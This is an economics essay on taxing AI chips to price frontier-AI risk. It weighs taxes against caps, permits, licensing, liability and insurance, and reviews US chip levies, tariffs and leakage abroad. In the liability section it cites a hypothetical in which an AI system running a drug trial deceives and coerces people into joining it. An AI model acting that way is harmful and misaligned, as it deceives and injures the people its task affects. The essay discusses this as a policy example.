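A government that doubts its tax rate could fix the number of chips instead. If it knew every cost and benefit, it could reach the same result either way. In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which does better when the government must choose before it knows what the policy will cost firms. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is approximately

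Δ = σ² (*B*″ + *C*″) / (2 *C*″²)

For chips, the symbols mean the following:

- Δ is the expected gain, in money, from using a tax instead of a cap. If it is negative, the cap is better.
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about the marginal cost of cutting back, meaning what buyers lose by giving up one more chip.
- *C*″ is how fast that marginal cost rises as buyers give up more chips. It is positive.
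- *B*″ is how fast the harm avoided per chip changes as buyers give up more chips. It is zero or negative, because the first chips given up avoid at least as much harm as later ones.

The sign of Δ depends only on whether the harm per chip or the cost of cutting back changes faster. A cap is better if the harm changes faster, and a tax is better if the cost does.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government expects a tax of $10,000 per chip to cut sales from 10 million chips to 5 million, which is its best estimate of the right number. The marginal cost of cutting back rises by $2,000 for each million chips given up. The government's estimate of this cost may be off by $4,000 a chip, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. With a cap of 5 million, companies buy 5 million chips in either case. With the tax, they buy 7 million if giving up chips costs more than the government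 expected, and 3 million if it costs less.

| Rise in harm per chip for each extra million sold (invented) | Expected loss from the cap | Expected loss from the tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | $0 |
| $2,000 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $6,000 | $1 billion | $9 billion |

In the first row, every chip does $10,000 of harm, so a $10,000 tax equals the harm per chip however many chips companies buy. In the last row, the seven-millionth chip does $22,000 of harm, but its buyer still pays only $10,000 in tax.

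The government's uncertainty about the harm itself does not appear in the formula, because it makes both policies worse by the same amount. The government needs an estimate of the harm to set a cap as well as a tax, so the common objection that nobody knows the harm from frontier AI is no reason to prefer a cap.

Weitzman assumes, however, that errors about the harm are unrelated to errors about the cost of cutting back. For AI, they are probably related. Jones points out that the most dangerous forms of AI are likely to be the ones that could raise living standards most. Companies would then most want to buy chips when the chips do the most harm. Suppose that in the table's first row each chip does $14,000 of harm if cutting back costs more than expected, and $6,000 if it costs less. The cap of 5 million is then exactly right in both cases, and the tax loses $4 billion. Weitzman gives the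 general result in a footnote, and it may be the best theoretical argument against a fixed-rate chip tax.

The reason most climate economists prefer taxes to caps doesn't apply to chips. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that the damage comes from the total carbon dioxide accumulated in the air. Emissions over five or ten years add only a small fraction to that total, so the harm per tonne hardly changes with the amount emitted. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, find that for greenhouse gases a price brings several times the net benefit of a quantity limit. By contrast, the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing so fast that a single year's chips can make up more than half of it, so the harm per chip could change a great deal within the year.

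Weitzman acknowledges that the choice would matter less if the government could revise the policy continually. A tax authority could avoid much of the loss in the example by raising the rate every few months as chips became more valuable. The rate would adjust much more slowly if Congress had to pass a new law to change it.

### Whether AI risk has a threshold

A cap is most useful when harm jumps at a known point. One of Weitzman's examples is the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof applies this reasoning to AI and would use caps against loss of control and catastrophic misuse, where a disaster either happens or does not. felipecalerof thinks taxes are a better fit for harms that grow gradually, such as disruption to society.

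But even when disaster would strike suddenly at some threshold, expected harm rises steeply only if people know fairly precisely where the threshold is. In the earlier threshold example, a flat tax worked well because uncertainty spread $1 billion of expected harm over 100,000 chips. If researchers could narrow the range to between 149,000 and 151,000 chips, each chip within it would add $500,000 of expected harm and chips outside it would add none. A cap of 149,000 chips per developer would then be much better than any flat tax.

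Nobody can say precisely how much compute makes a model dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Further training can change what a finished model does, and it usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the original. Even if there is a level of compute above which models become dangerous, that level will fall as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that compute is an indirect measure of risk, but still recommends thresholds because officials can measure compute objectively and act before a model is finished. It would let regulators revise the thresholds quickly.

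On the evidence so far, expected harm probably rises fairly smoothly over a wide range. This favors a tax over a cap in Weitzman's basic formula, though the link between the danger of chips and their value to buyers counts against the tax.

Another argument for caps does not depend on how the harm scales. Keep the Future Human, a proposal to prevent runaway superintelligence, calls for a hard limit on the computation that goes into an AI system, because rivals will hold back only if they can check that others are doing so too. A tax would not give them that assurance, since a rich competitor could pay it and carry on.

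A cap on total chip sales would work poorly because one company could buy most of the permitted chips. The limit felipecalerof proposes applies to the compute each company uses for research and development in a year, with a lower limit on any single training run as a backstop. Below the main limit, a company would pay a tax that rises with its research compute. It could earn a higher limit by giving regulators convincing evidence that it can manage the extra risk.

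Weitzman's later paper supports combining price and quantity limits, because a well-designed combination does better than either alone. felipecalerof acknowledges that the plan has drawbacks. Companies could split themselves up or relabel research as customer service. A limit on each company would also hold back only the leaders, so more followers would catch up. If a government imposed a cap for six months and then lifted it, developers would have better chips and methods waiting, and progress would briefly be faster than before.

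### Tradable compute permits

A government can cap total chip sales or compute use without deciding who gets what. It issues a fixed number of tradable permits, each allowing its holder to buy one chip or use a certain amount of compute. If the government issued 5 million chip permits in the Weitzman example, the number of chips sold would stay the same, while the permit price would settle at $14,000 or $6,000, depending on how much companies wanted the chips. Permits would mostly go to the buyers who valued them most, as chips do under a tax.

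The most developed cap proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), has a different purpose. It aims to reduce emissions and help universities and small firms compete by having companies use less computation when they run AI models. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI would need at least 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing $3.6 billion, to answer its users' questions, and few newcomers can afford that. Under their system, an efficient small company could sell the allowances it did not need.

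Bornstein and Bedi describe "grandfathering", a common way of giving out free allowances in which each company receives a fraction of what it used in the past. A developer that used 100 units might get 90 this year. If a government did this with frontier compute, the companies that had already built the largest systems would receive the most permits, and a careful newcomer would have to buy from them.

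Under benchmarking, a company's allowance is its current output multiplied by the compute an efficient producer would use per unit of output. If the benchmark is 2 units of compute per thousand answers, a company that produces a million answers gets 2,000 units, and one that produces twice as many gets twice the allowance. This rewards efficiency without limiting growth, which suits Bornstein and Bedi's aims but would be useless for limiting dangerous capabilities.

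American export controls limited the chips available to Chinese developers, and Bornstein and Bedi believe that this pushed one of them, DeepSeek, to find ways of matching frontier models at a fraction of the cost. This is their favourite example of efficiency, but for a government using a cap to limit what AI systems can do, it would mean that the cap had lost much of its effect.

Trading also moves permits towards the companies willing to pay most. If those companies are also the most dangerous, as felipecalerof fears, the same number of permits will lead to more harm with trading than without it. Taxes have the same weakness. A government could forbid sales of permits to frontier developers, but it would then be deciding case by case who may do what, which is closer to licensing.

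### Testing and licences

A licence requires a developer to meet conditions before it trains or releases a model. Its main advantage over a tax is that the government can first find out whether the particular model is dangerous.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would bring $2 billion of benefits but has a one-in-ten chance of doing $50 billion of damage. Its expected harm is $5 billion, so releasing it untested would be a mistake, and a $5 billion tax would rightly prevent it. But if a $100 million test can reveal whether the model is dangerous, society can release it in the nine cases out of ten where it is safe. The expected gain, after the cost of the test, is then $1.7 billion, which society would lose under the tax.

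In a formal analysis, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that corrective taxes cannot achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes. For example, a developer that is sure its model is harmless sees little point in delaying the release for a test. In their solution, the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial under controlled conditions. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the model or must withdraw it. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that testing and approval alone were not enough, but that cheap compulsory tests combined with liability came close to the best outcome.

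This is a serious objection to relying on a tax alone. It is less clear that regulators could run the better system, because a trial helps only if it reveals the danger and the danger has not already arisen during training. Compute can at least help them decide whom to watch. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for requirements such as registration, where a badly placed threshold does little damage. Rules that stop a developer from deploying a model require regulators to weigh costs and benefits carefully. A chip tax lies in between, since a wrong rate does more damage than an unnecessary registration requirement but usually less than an unnecessary ban.

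### Liability when nobody can pay

Liability would spare the government from estimating most harms in advance. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability suits AI better than a tax. A tax works for carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from a tonne, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, Weil thinks, it is hard to estimate how much risk a laboratory's decision adds, but a court can often trace an injury to the system that caused it.

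Weil favours strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. The company then has a reason to look for new safety measures as well as adopt the usual ones. This works only if the company can pay for the damage, so it fails for a catastrophe too large for any company to cover.

To deal with this, Weil would make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 victims as punitive damages of $20 million each.

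These damages give the company the right incentive only if risky deployments reliably end in such lawsuits. If only one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of risk. A court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, which many companies could not pay. Weil admits in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. Courts would therefore have to award the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

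Current American law would also be an obstacle, because courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award many times the actual harm. Weil wants legislators to change the law before a case arises, so that developers know what to expect.

Weil would also require companies to buy insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would examine a model before its release, and a developer without an insurer or enough capital of its own could not deploy it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that doesn't have to pay for the harm it does to others has no liability to insure.

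Even compulsory insurance covers very little of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $20 billion, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100 trillion disaster. The fair premium for the insured part is $20 million, but the expected loss is $100 billion, so the developer would pay for one five-thousandth of the risk. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to insure themselves up to a limit and leaves the public to bear the rest. Weil rejects this model for AI because it would leave developers with too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

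Bornstein and Bedi briefly suggest a deposit instead. A developer would hand over money before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set time. The government would not have to try to collect from a bankrupt company, but the deposit could not exceed what the developer could raise.

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes further gaps in liability. If a company publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading company then rushes and causes an accident, no court would hold the first company responsible. Some catastrophes may also happen without smaller accidents first. A tax can cover both cases, because the government collects it before any harm occurs and doesn't have to prove who caused it. A tax therefore makes more sense as a supplement to liability than as a replacement, with a rate that reflects only the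 risk liability leaves unpriced.

Punitive damages require the estimate that liability seemed to avoid, because a jury has to judge how likely and how severe the disaster was. Weil responds that regulators and tax officials need such an estimate too, and that a jury makes its own after seeing how the system failed. Having that evidence is a real advantage, but only if the first serious failure is survivable.

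### The case for a modest tax

A tax can still be justified despite this uncertainty. With competitive sellers and straight-line demand, as in the earlier examples, any tax smaller than twice the harm is better than none. A $2,000 tax is therefore worthwhile if the average harm, weighted across buyers, is more than $1,000 a chip. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that chips do no harm, and a 10 per cent chance that each chip does $20,000 of harm, should choose a tax of $2,000.

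The assumption about sellers is the weak point. If sellers charge a large markup, as in the single-seller example, even a small tax can be harmful. When factories are at full capacity, the tax's only benefit is the revenue.

Jones leaves open whether a tax on GPUs should pay for safety research, but such research deserves support. Companies do too little of it because everyone can use what any one of them discovers, and Weil concedes that liability alone would not solve this problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. That money would arrive only after an accident, whereas a chip tax would raise money every year.

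A tax of $500 on each of 10 million chips would raise $5 billion. That would pay for a lot of research and inspection, but it is far below the spending that is usually optimal in Jones's model. Raising 1% of American national income, about $290 billion, would take a tax of $29,000 a chip, even if sales did not fall.

Faivre and Cen also want AI taxes to pay for oversight. Many proposed rules depend on audits and monitoring that governments have not funded, and public agencies struggle to hire experts whom AI companies also want. A levy on chips would give regulators more money as the industry grew, but it would also give them an interest in that growth, and their budget would fall if the tax succeeded in reducing sales. Lawmakers could limit both problems by guaranteeing the agency a minimum budget and sending any surplus to the treasury.

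A tax may be politically easier to adopt than better-designed rules. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, whereas other laws often need a larger one to overcome a filibuster. A government could start with a low rate and raise it if evidence of danger grew. Felipecalerof sees the appeal of introducing a weak restraint early, but also sees a danger that a government with such a tool will use it where something else would work better.

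## Collecting the tax: definitions, existing chip levies and leakage

The sixth premise is that a government can collect the tax without much leakage. Chips look easier to tax than tokens or training runs because they are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain, which Sastry and colleagues described in 2024.

That supply chain is still concentrated. TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced chips in factories outside the United States, according to Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax*. The US government estimates that the country fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of all the chips it needs, so most of the rest pass through customs. But more companies design AI chips than a few years ago, and China increasingly makes its own. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that domestic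 chips already dominate the Chinese market. A tax that relied on TSMC's records would miss those chips.

### Which chips to tax

A law taxing AI chips has to distinguish them from the processors in laptops, games consoles and cars. This is difficult because gaming chips do much the same calculations as AI chips. American export controls make exceptions for consumer chips, but as gaming chips get faster, people could use them for the work that the controls are meant to prevent.

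A performance threshold is the obvious way to define which chips are taxed. Suppose a government taxes chips that score above 5,000 on some performance scale, and charges 35 cents for every point of a chip's score. The tax would be $5,600 on a chip that scores 16,000 and $1,785 on one that scores 5,100, but nothing on one that scores 5,000, so manufacturers would design chips to score no more than 5,000. The government could remove this jump by taxing only the points above 5,000. But under either rule, a manufacturer could avoid the tax by replacing the large chip with four chips that score 4,000 each, unless the law added their scores together. Since 2023, American export rules have also used performance per unit of chip area, which makes splitting a chip less useful for avoiding them.

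The law must also define the unit it taxes. American customs statistics count "digital processing units", which include whole servers. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an article from a technology lobby group, reports that the number imported from Mexico fell by 9 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. A fixed tax on each server would have raised less from these imports in 2025 than in 2019. A chip tax therefore has to count the chips inside each server, and preferably measure their performance.

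### Chips that nobody sells

Google designs TPUs for its own data centres and pays other companies to make them. If a law taxed only finished chips sold to outside customers, Google would save $5,625 on each chip in the earlier example, or $5.6 billion on a million chips. Its rivals would have a strong reason to design their own chips too.

American excise law already treats a manufacturer that uses its own taxable product as if it had sold the product. A chip tax law would still have to define the manufacturer when one company designs a chip, another makes it and a third packages it with memory. It could assign that role to the company that owns the chip when it leaves the packaging plant, and tax the importer if the plant is abroad.

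An import tariff also covers Google's chips, because it applies when goods enter the country, whether or not they are sold. But it misses chips made domestically, which cause just as much harm. A corrective tax would need to charge domestic and imported chips equally.

### The 15 per cent deal with Nvidia and AMD

No existing levy on AI chips aims to price the harms of frontier AI, but the American ones provide some evidence about collection. In April 2025 the US government banned Nvidia and AMD from selling certain AI chips to China, then agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, settled the terms with President Trump on 6 August, according to the Tax Policy Center, and the Commerce Department approved the export licences two days later. One Wall Street research firm expected the deal to raise about $2 billion.

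The government did not turn the deal into a rule. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said later that month that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. A company filing quoted by Capital Brief shows that Nvidia had not yet shipped any chips under the licences, so the government had nothing to collect.

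Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, later told Congress he had refused the payment because he saw no legal basis for it, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). Huang's testimony suggests a longer negotiation. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that the administration once proposed a 50 per cent share, that Huang suggested 15 per cent, and that he eventually accepted 25 per cent. He also said Nvidia would comply with a properly enacted rule that applied to the whole industry. The failure of the 15 per cent deal is therefore weak evidence against an ordinary chip tax, which would meet both conditions.

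### The ban on export taxes

Teter had reason to doubt the deal, because the US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Tax Policy Center suggests that this is why neither the companies nor the administration called the payment a tax. It also doubts that the payment was voluntary, because the companies may not have received licences without it.

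Calling the charge a fee might not make it lawful. Ramzanali's list of possible AI taxes includes an AI chip "export fee". But in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the harbour. A fee for processing export licences might be lawful if it roughly covered the cost of the work, but it would then be far smaller than the possible harm from the chips.

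A general tax on making chips is safer. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on a kind of processed cheese even though the manufacturer had made it for an export contract. The tax applied to everyone who made such cheese, wherever they sold it. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably tax every AI chip made in the United States, including those later exported.

### The 25 per cent tariff

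In January 2026 the Trump administration found a way to charge for sales to China without taxing exports. It imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain AI chips entering the United States, through a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff relies on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

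The government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China but required the chips to pass through the United States so that it could collect the tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export. The proclamation doesn't allow this refund, so the import duty acts as an export tax. Reason calls this a constitutional workaround.

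The definition of a taxable chip is very narrow. CBP's *Guidance*, from the US customs agency, describes two bands of performance and memory speed, with performance scores of 14,000 to 17,500 in the first and 20,800 to 21,100 in the second. These limits fit the two chips named in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A chip that scores above 21,100 is not taxed, however powerful it is. The older H100 has the same peak calculating speed as the H200 but slower memory, so it appears to fall outside both bands.

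Even chips within the bands are exempt if the importer intends them for research, startups, consumer products, factories, public agencies or large American data centres, meaning those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A smaller data centre has to qualify under another exemption or pay. The rules spare the largest AI projects and the fastest chips, which is nearly the opposite of what a corrective tax on frontier AI would do.

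As a result, the tariff has hardly affected the American AI industry. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 largely untaxed. A 25 per cent duty on all of them would have raised $35.8 billion if importers had bought just as many. That figure overstates the revenue lost on AI chips because the customs category also includes other computers.

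Chip sales to China also raised very little. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The following month, The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) put the first shipments at less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue. If customs charged the duty on the full sale price, it collected less than about $220 million on these shipments.

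The US had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for sale to Chinese companies, according to BigGo Finance, but both governments limited the trade. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, the duty on all of them would have been $4.35 billion. In November Kress, by then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. The low revenue mostly reflects exemptions and trade controls, so it is not evidence that customs officers cannot collect a chip tax.

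### The wider tariffs that did not arrive

The January proclamation was meant to be the first of two phases. In the second, the government would tax semiconductors more broadly and reduce the tariff for companies that invested in American production. The Commerce Department also had to report on data-centre chips by 1 July, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The government had still not published the report in late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

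At about the same time, officials were considering tariffs on servers, laptops and games consoles. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* summarises a Politico report that the January exemptions might not survive. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured basing the number of chips each company could import duty-free on how much production it had promised in the United States. On 2 September Lutnick confirmed that the administration was preparing a "targeted" tariff and said companies producing in America would not pay it, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

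On 23 October, CCIA said the data-centre exemption was still under review. In late November, the government proposed a separate set of tariffs. The office of the US Trade Representative found that 14 economies had unfair policies on manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026), the draft tariff on Taiwanese goods goes up to 15 per cent but would exempt servers, processing units and integrated circuits. Power supplies and fans imported separately would be exempt only for use in civil aircraft, so a company could avoid the tariff on these parts by importing them inside a complete server.

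None of these new tariffs was in effect on 3 December, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies, Led by Vietnam* (2026), and the public can comment until 5 January 2027. The government has not yet published a finding on Mexico, which ships many servers to the United States.

An agreement with Taiwan would weaken a wider tariff too. Reason reports that Taiwanese companies building American chip factories may import 2.5 times their planned capacity duty-free during construction. A company building a factory for a million chips a year could import 2.5 million duty-free. Such exemptions make sense for attracting factories, but they would largely defeat a tax meant to price harm.

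### Moving the chips abroad

Leakage is easy for AI because the people who use a chip don't need to be near it. A developer in California can train a model in a data centre in another country, and its customers may not notice. If the United States taxed only chips installed within its borders, the developer could avoid the tax by building a data centre abroad or renting chips in one.

Chinese developers already use computing abroad to some extent. James reports that the United States has licensed up to about 100,000 H200s for each Chinese company, and that most of these chips must stay outside mainland China. BigGo Finance reports that the United States has also tightened its controls since mid-November on data centres in other countries that serve China remotely. A government could similarly extend a chip tax by charging its own developers for the foreign computing they use. It would need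 reliable records of that use, which is the main difficulty with a tax on chip-hours.

How much data centre construction would move abroad depends on what else makes a country attractive. CCIA calculates that a 25 per cent tariff on semiconductors and servers would act like a 15.6 per cent tax on building an American data centre. A company that could build abroad for 10 per cent more than the untaxed American cost would then save money by doing so. Cheap electricity, fast connections or security concerns could still keep it in America.

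CCIA also estimates that the tariff would put about $900 billion of planned American investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. The group represents companies that would pay the tariff, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Stan describes the investment at risk in the group's earlier study as capacity that companies would cancel, delay or build elsewhere. The difference matters for a corrective tax, because cancelling a data centre may reduce the harm, while building it abroad probably doesn't.

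Bayesian Investor replies that data centres take years to move. This is only partly reassuring, because developers could put many of their new chips in new buildings abroad. At recent growth rates, chips installed after the tax began would provide most of the computing power in use two years later.

Illegal diversion is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips would give a single developer a lot of computing power, but they are a small share of world sales. The Tax Policy Center expects a tax on exports to China to increase smuggling.

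A moderate domestic tax would probably lead to less smuggling than an export ban does. Evading a $5,625 tax on a $40,000 chip saves at most $5,625, whereas a buyer who cannot get the chip legally may pay far more than the usual price. Large cloud companies also have too much to lose from hiding thousands of chips. A tax of $30,000 per chip would make evasion much more tempting.

### How leakage changes the rate

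A national government may set too low a rate even without leakage, because much of the harm falls on people abroad. If each chip does $10,000 of harm worldwide, a quarter of it to the country's own residents, a government that counts only their share will charge $2,500.

Leakage reduces the best rate further. Let *e* be the harm from a chip installed at home, *f* the harm from one installed abroad, and *L* the number of extra chips installed abroad for each chip that the tax removes at home. Removing one chip at home reduces total harm by *e* − *Lf*. If chips sell at cost, the best national tax is therefore

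*t* = *e* − *Lf*

The table shows the result when 0.6 chips appear abroad for each one removed at home.

| Harm the government counts (invented) | Best tax with no leakage | With leakage, foreign chips equally harmful | With leakage, foreign chips twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, $10,000 per chip | $10,000 | $4,000 | −$2,000 |
| Own residents, $2,500 per chip | $2,500 | $1,000 | −$500 |

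A negative tax is a subsidy for keeping chips at home. It could be the best policy if chips moved to countries with weaker safety rules or to less careful developers. If chips instead moved to a country that supervised AI more strictly, *f* would be smaller than *e* and the best tax would be higher.

Leakage is likely to be worst when chips are scarce. If factories are making as many as they can, any chip an American buyer gives up can go to a foreign buyer on the waiting list. *L* is then close to 1, and a national tax mainly changes where the chips are. Demand still exceeded supply in late 2026, so a tax on American buyers alone might have reduced the world's computing power very little.

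National self-interest could still justify a high rate if the danger is extinction, because even a government that cared only about its own citizens would want to prevent a small risk of losing them all. But the same danger would remain if the chips moved abroad, so such a government would have an even stronger reason to seek an international agreement.

### Taxing chips where they are made

A tax at the factory would prevent most of this leakage. If Taiwan charged $5,000 for every AI chip that TSMC made, the tax would cover both Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs, and companies couldn't avoid it by moving a data centre from Virginia to the Gulf. Officials would still have to define an AI chip, since TSMC also makes chips for phones and games, but they would have only a few factories to inspect. The American ban on export taxes would not apply to Taiwan.

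Taiwan would also raise $50 billion a year on 10 million chips, much of it from foreign companies and their customers. That would give Taiwan a reason to introduce the tax, but also to base the rate on revenue rather than on harm. The United States could retaliate, and Taiwan depends on it for trade and security. Taiwanese companies have already promised to invest $250 billion in the United States as part of the agreement that lowered American tariffs on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent.

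An agreement among supplier countries would be safer for Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the United States could together charge the same tax on every chip and refuse to supply factories that avoided it. China would be the largest source of leakage. A higher tax would make Chinese chips more attractive to buyers elsewhere and let Chinese manufacturers earn more by improving them. If the agreement left *L* at 0.1, the best tax in the example would be $9,000, compared with $4,000 for one country acting alone.

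The countries would have to agree on who keeps the money. Supplier countries could collect the tax unless the buyer's government charges at least as much. Each buyer's government would then have a reason to join, because otherwise the money would go abroad. The global minimum tax on corporate profits works similarly. Members would also have to stop governments from quietly returning the tax as subsidies. This is a realistic danger because, as Ramzanali finds, sales-tax exemptions and reduced property taxes already help fund the AI boom.

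Checking compliance with such an agreement would be easier than counting the computation in every training run, but persuading the suppliers to join may be difficult. In November the United States published draft tariffs of up to 15 per cent on goods from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, whose help it would need for the agreement.
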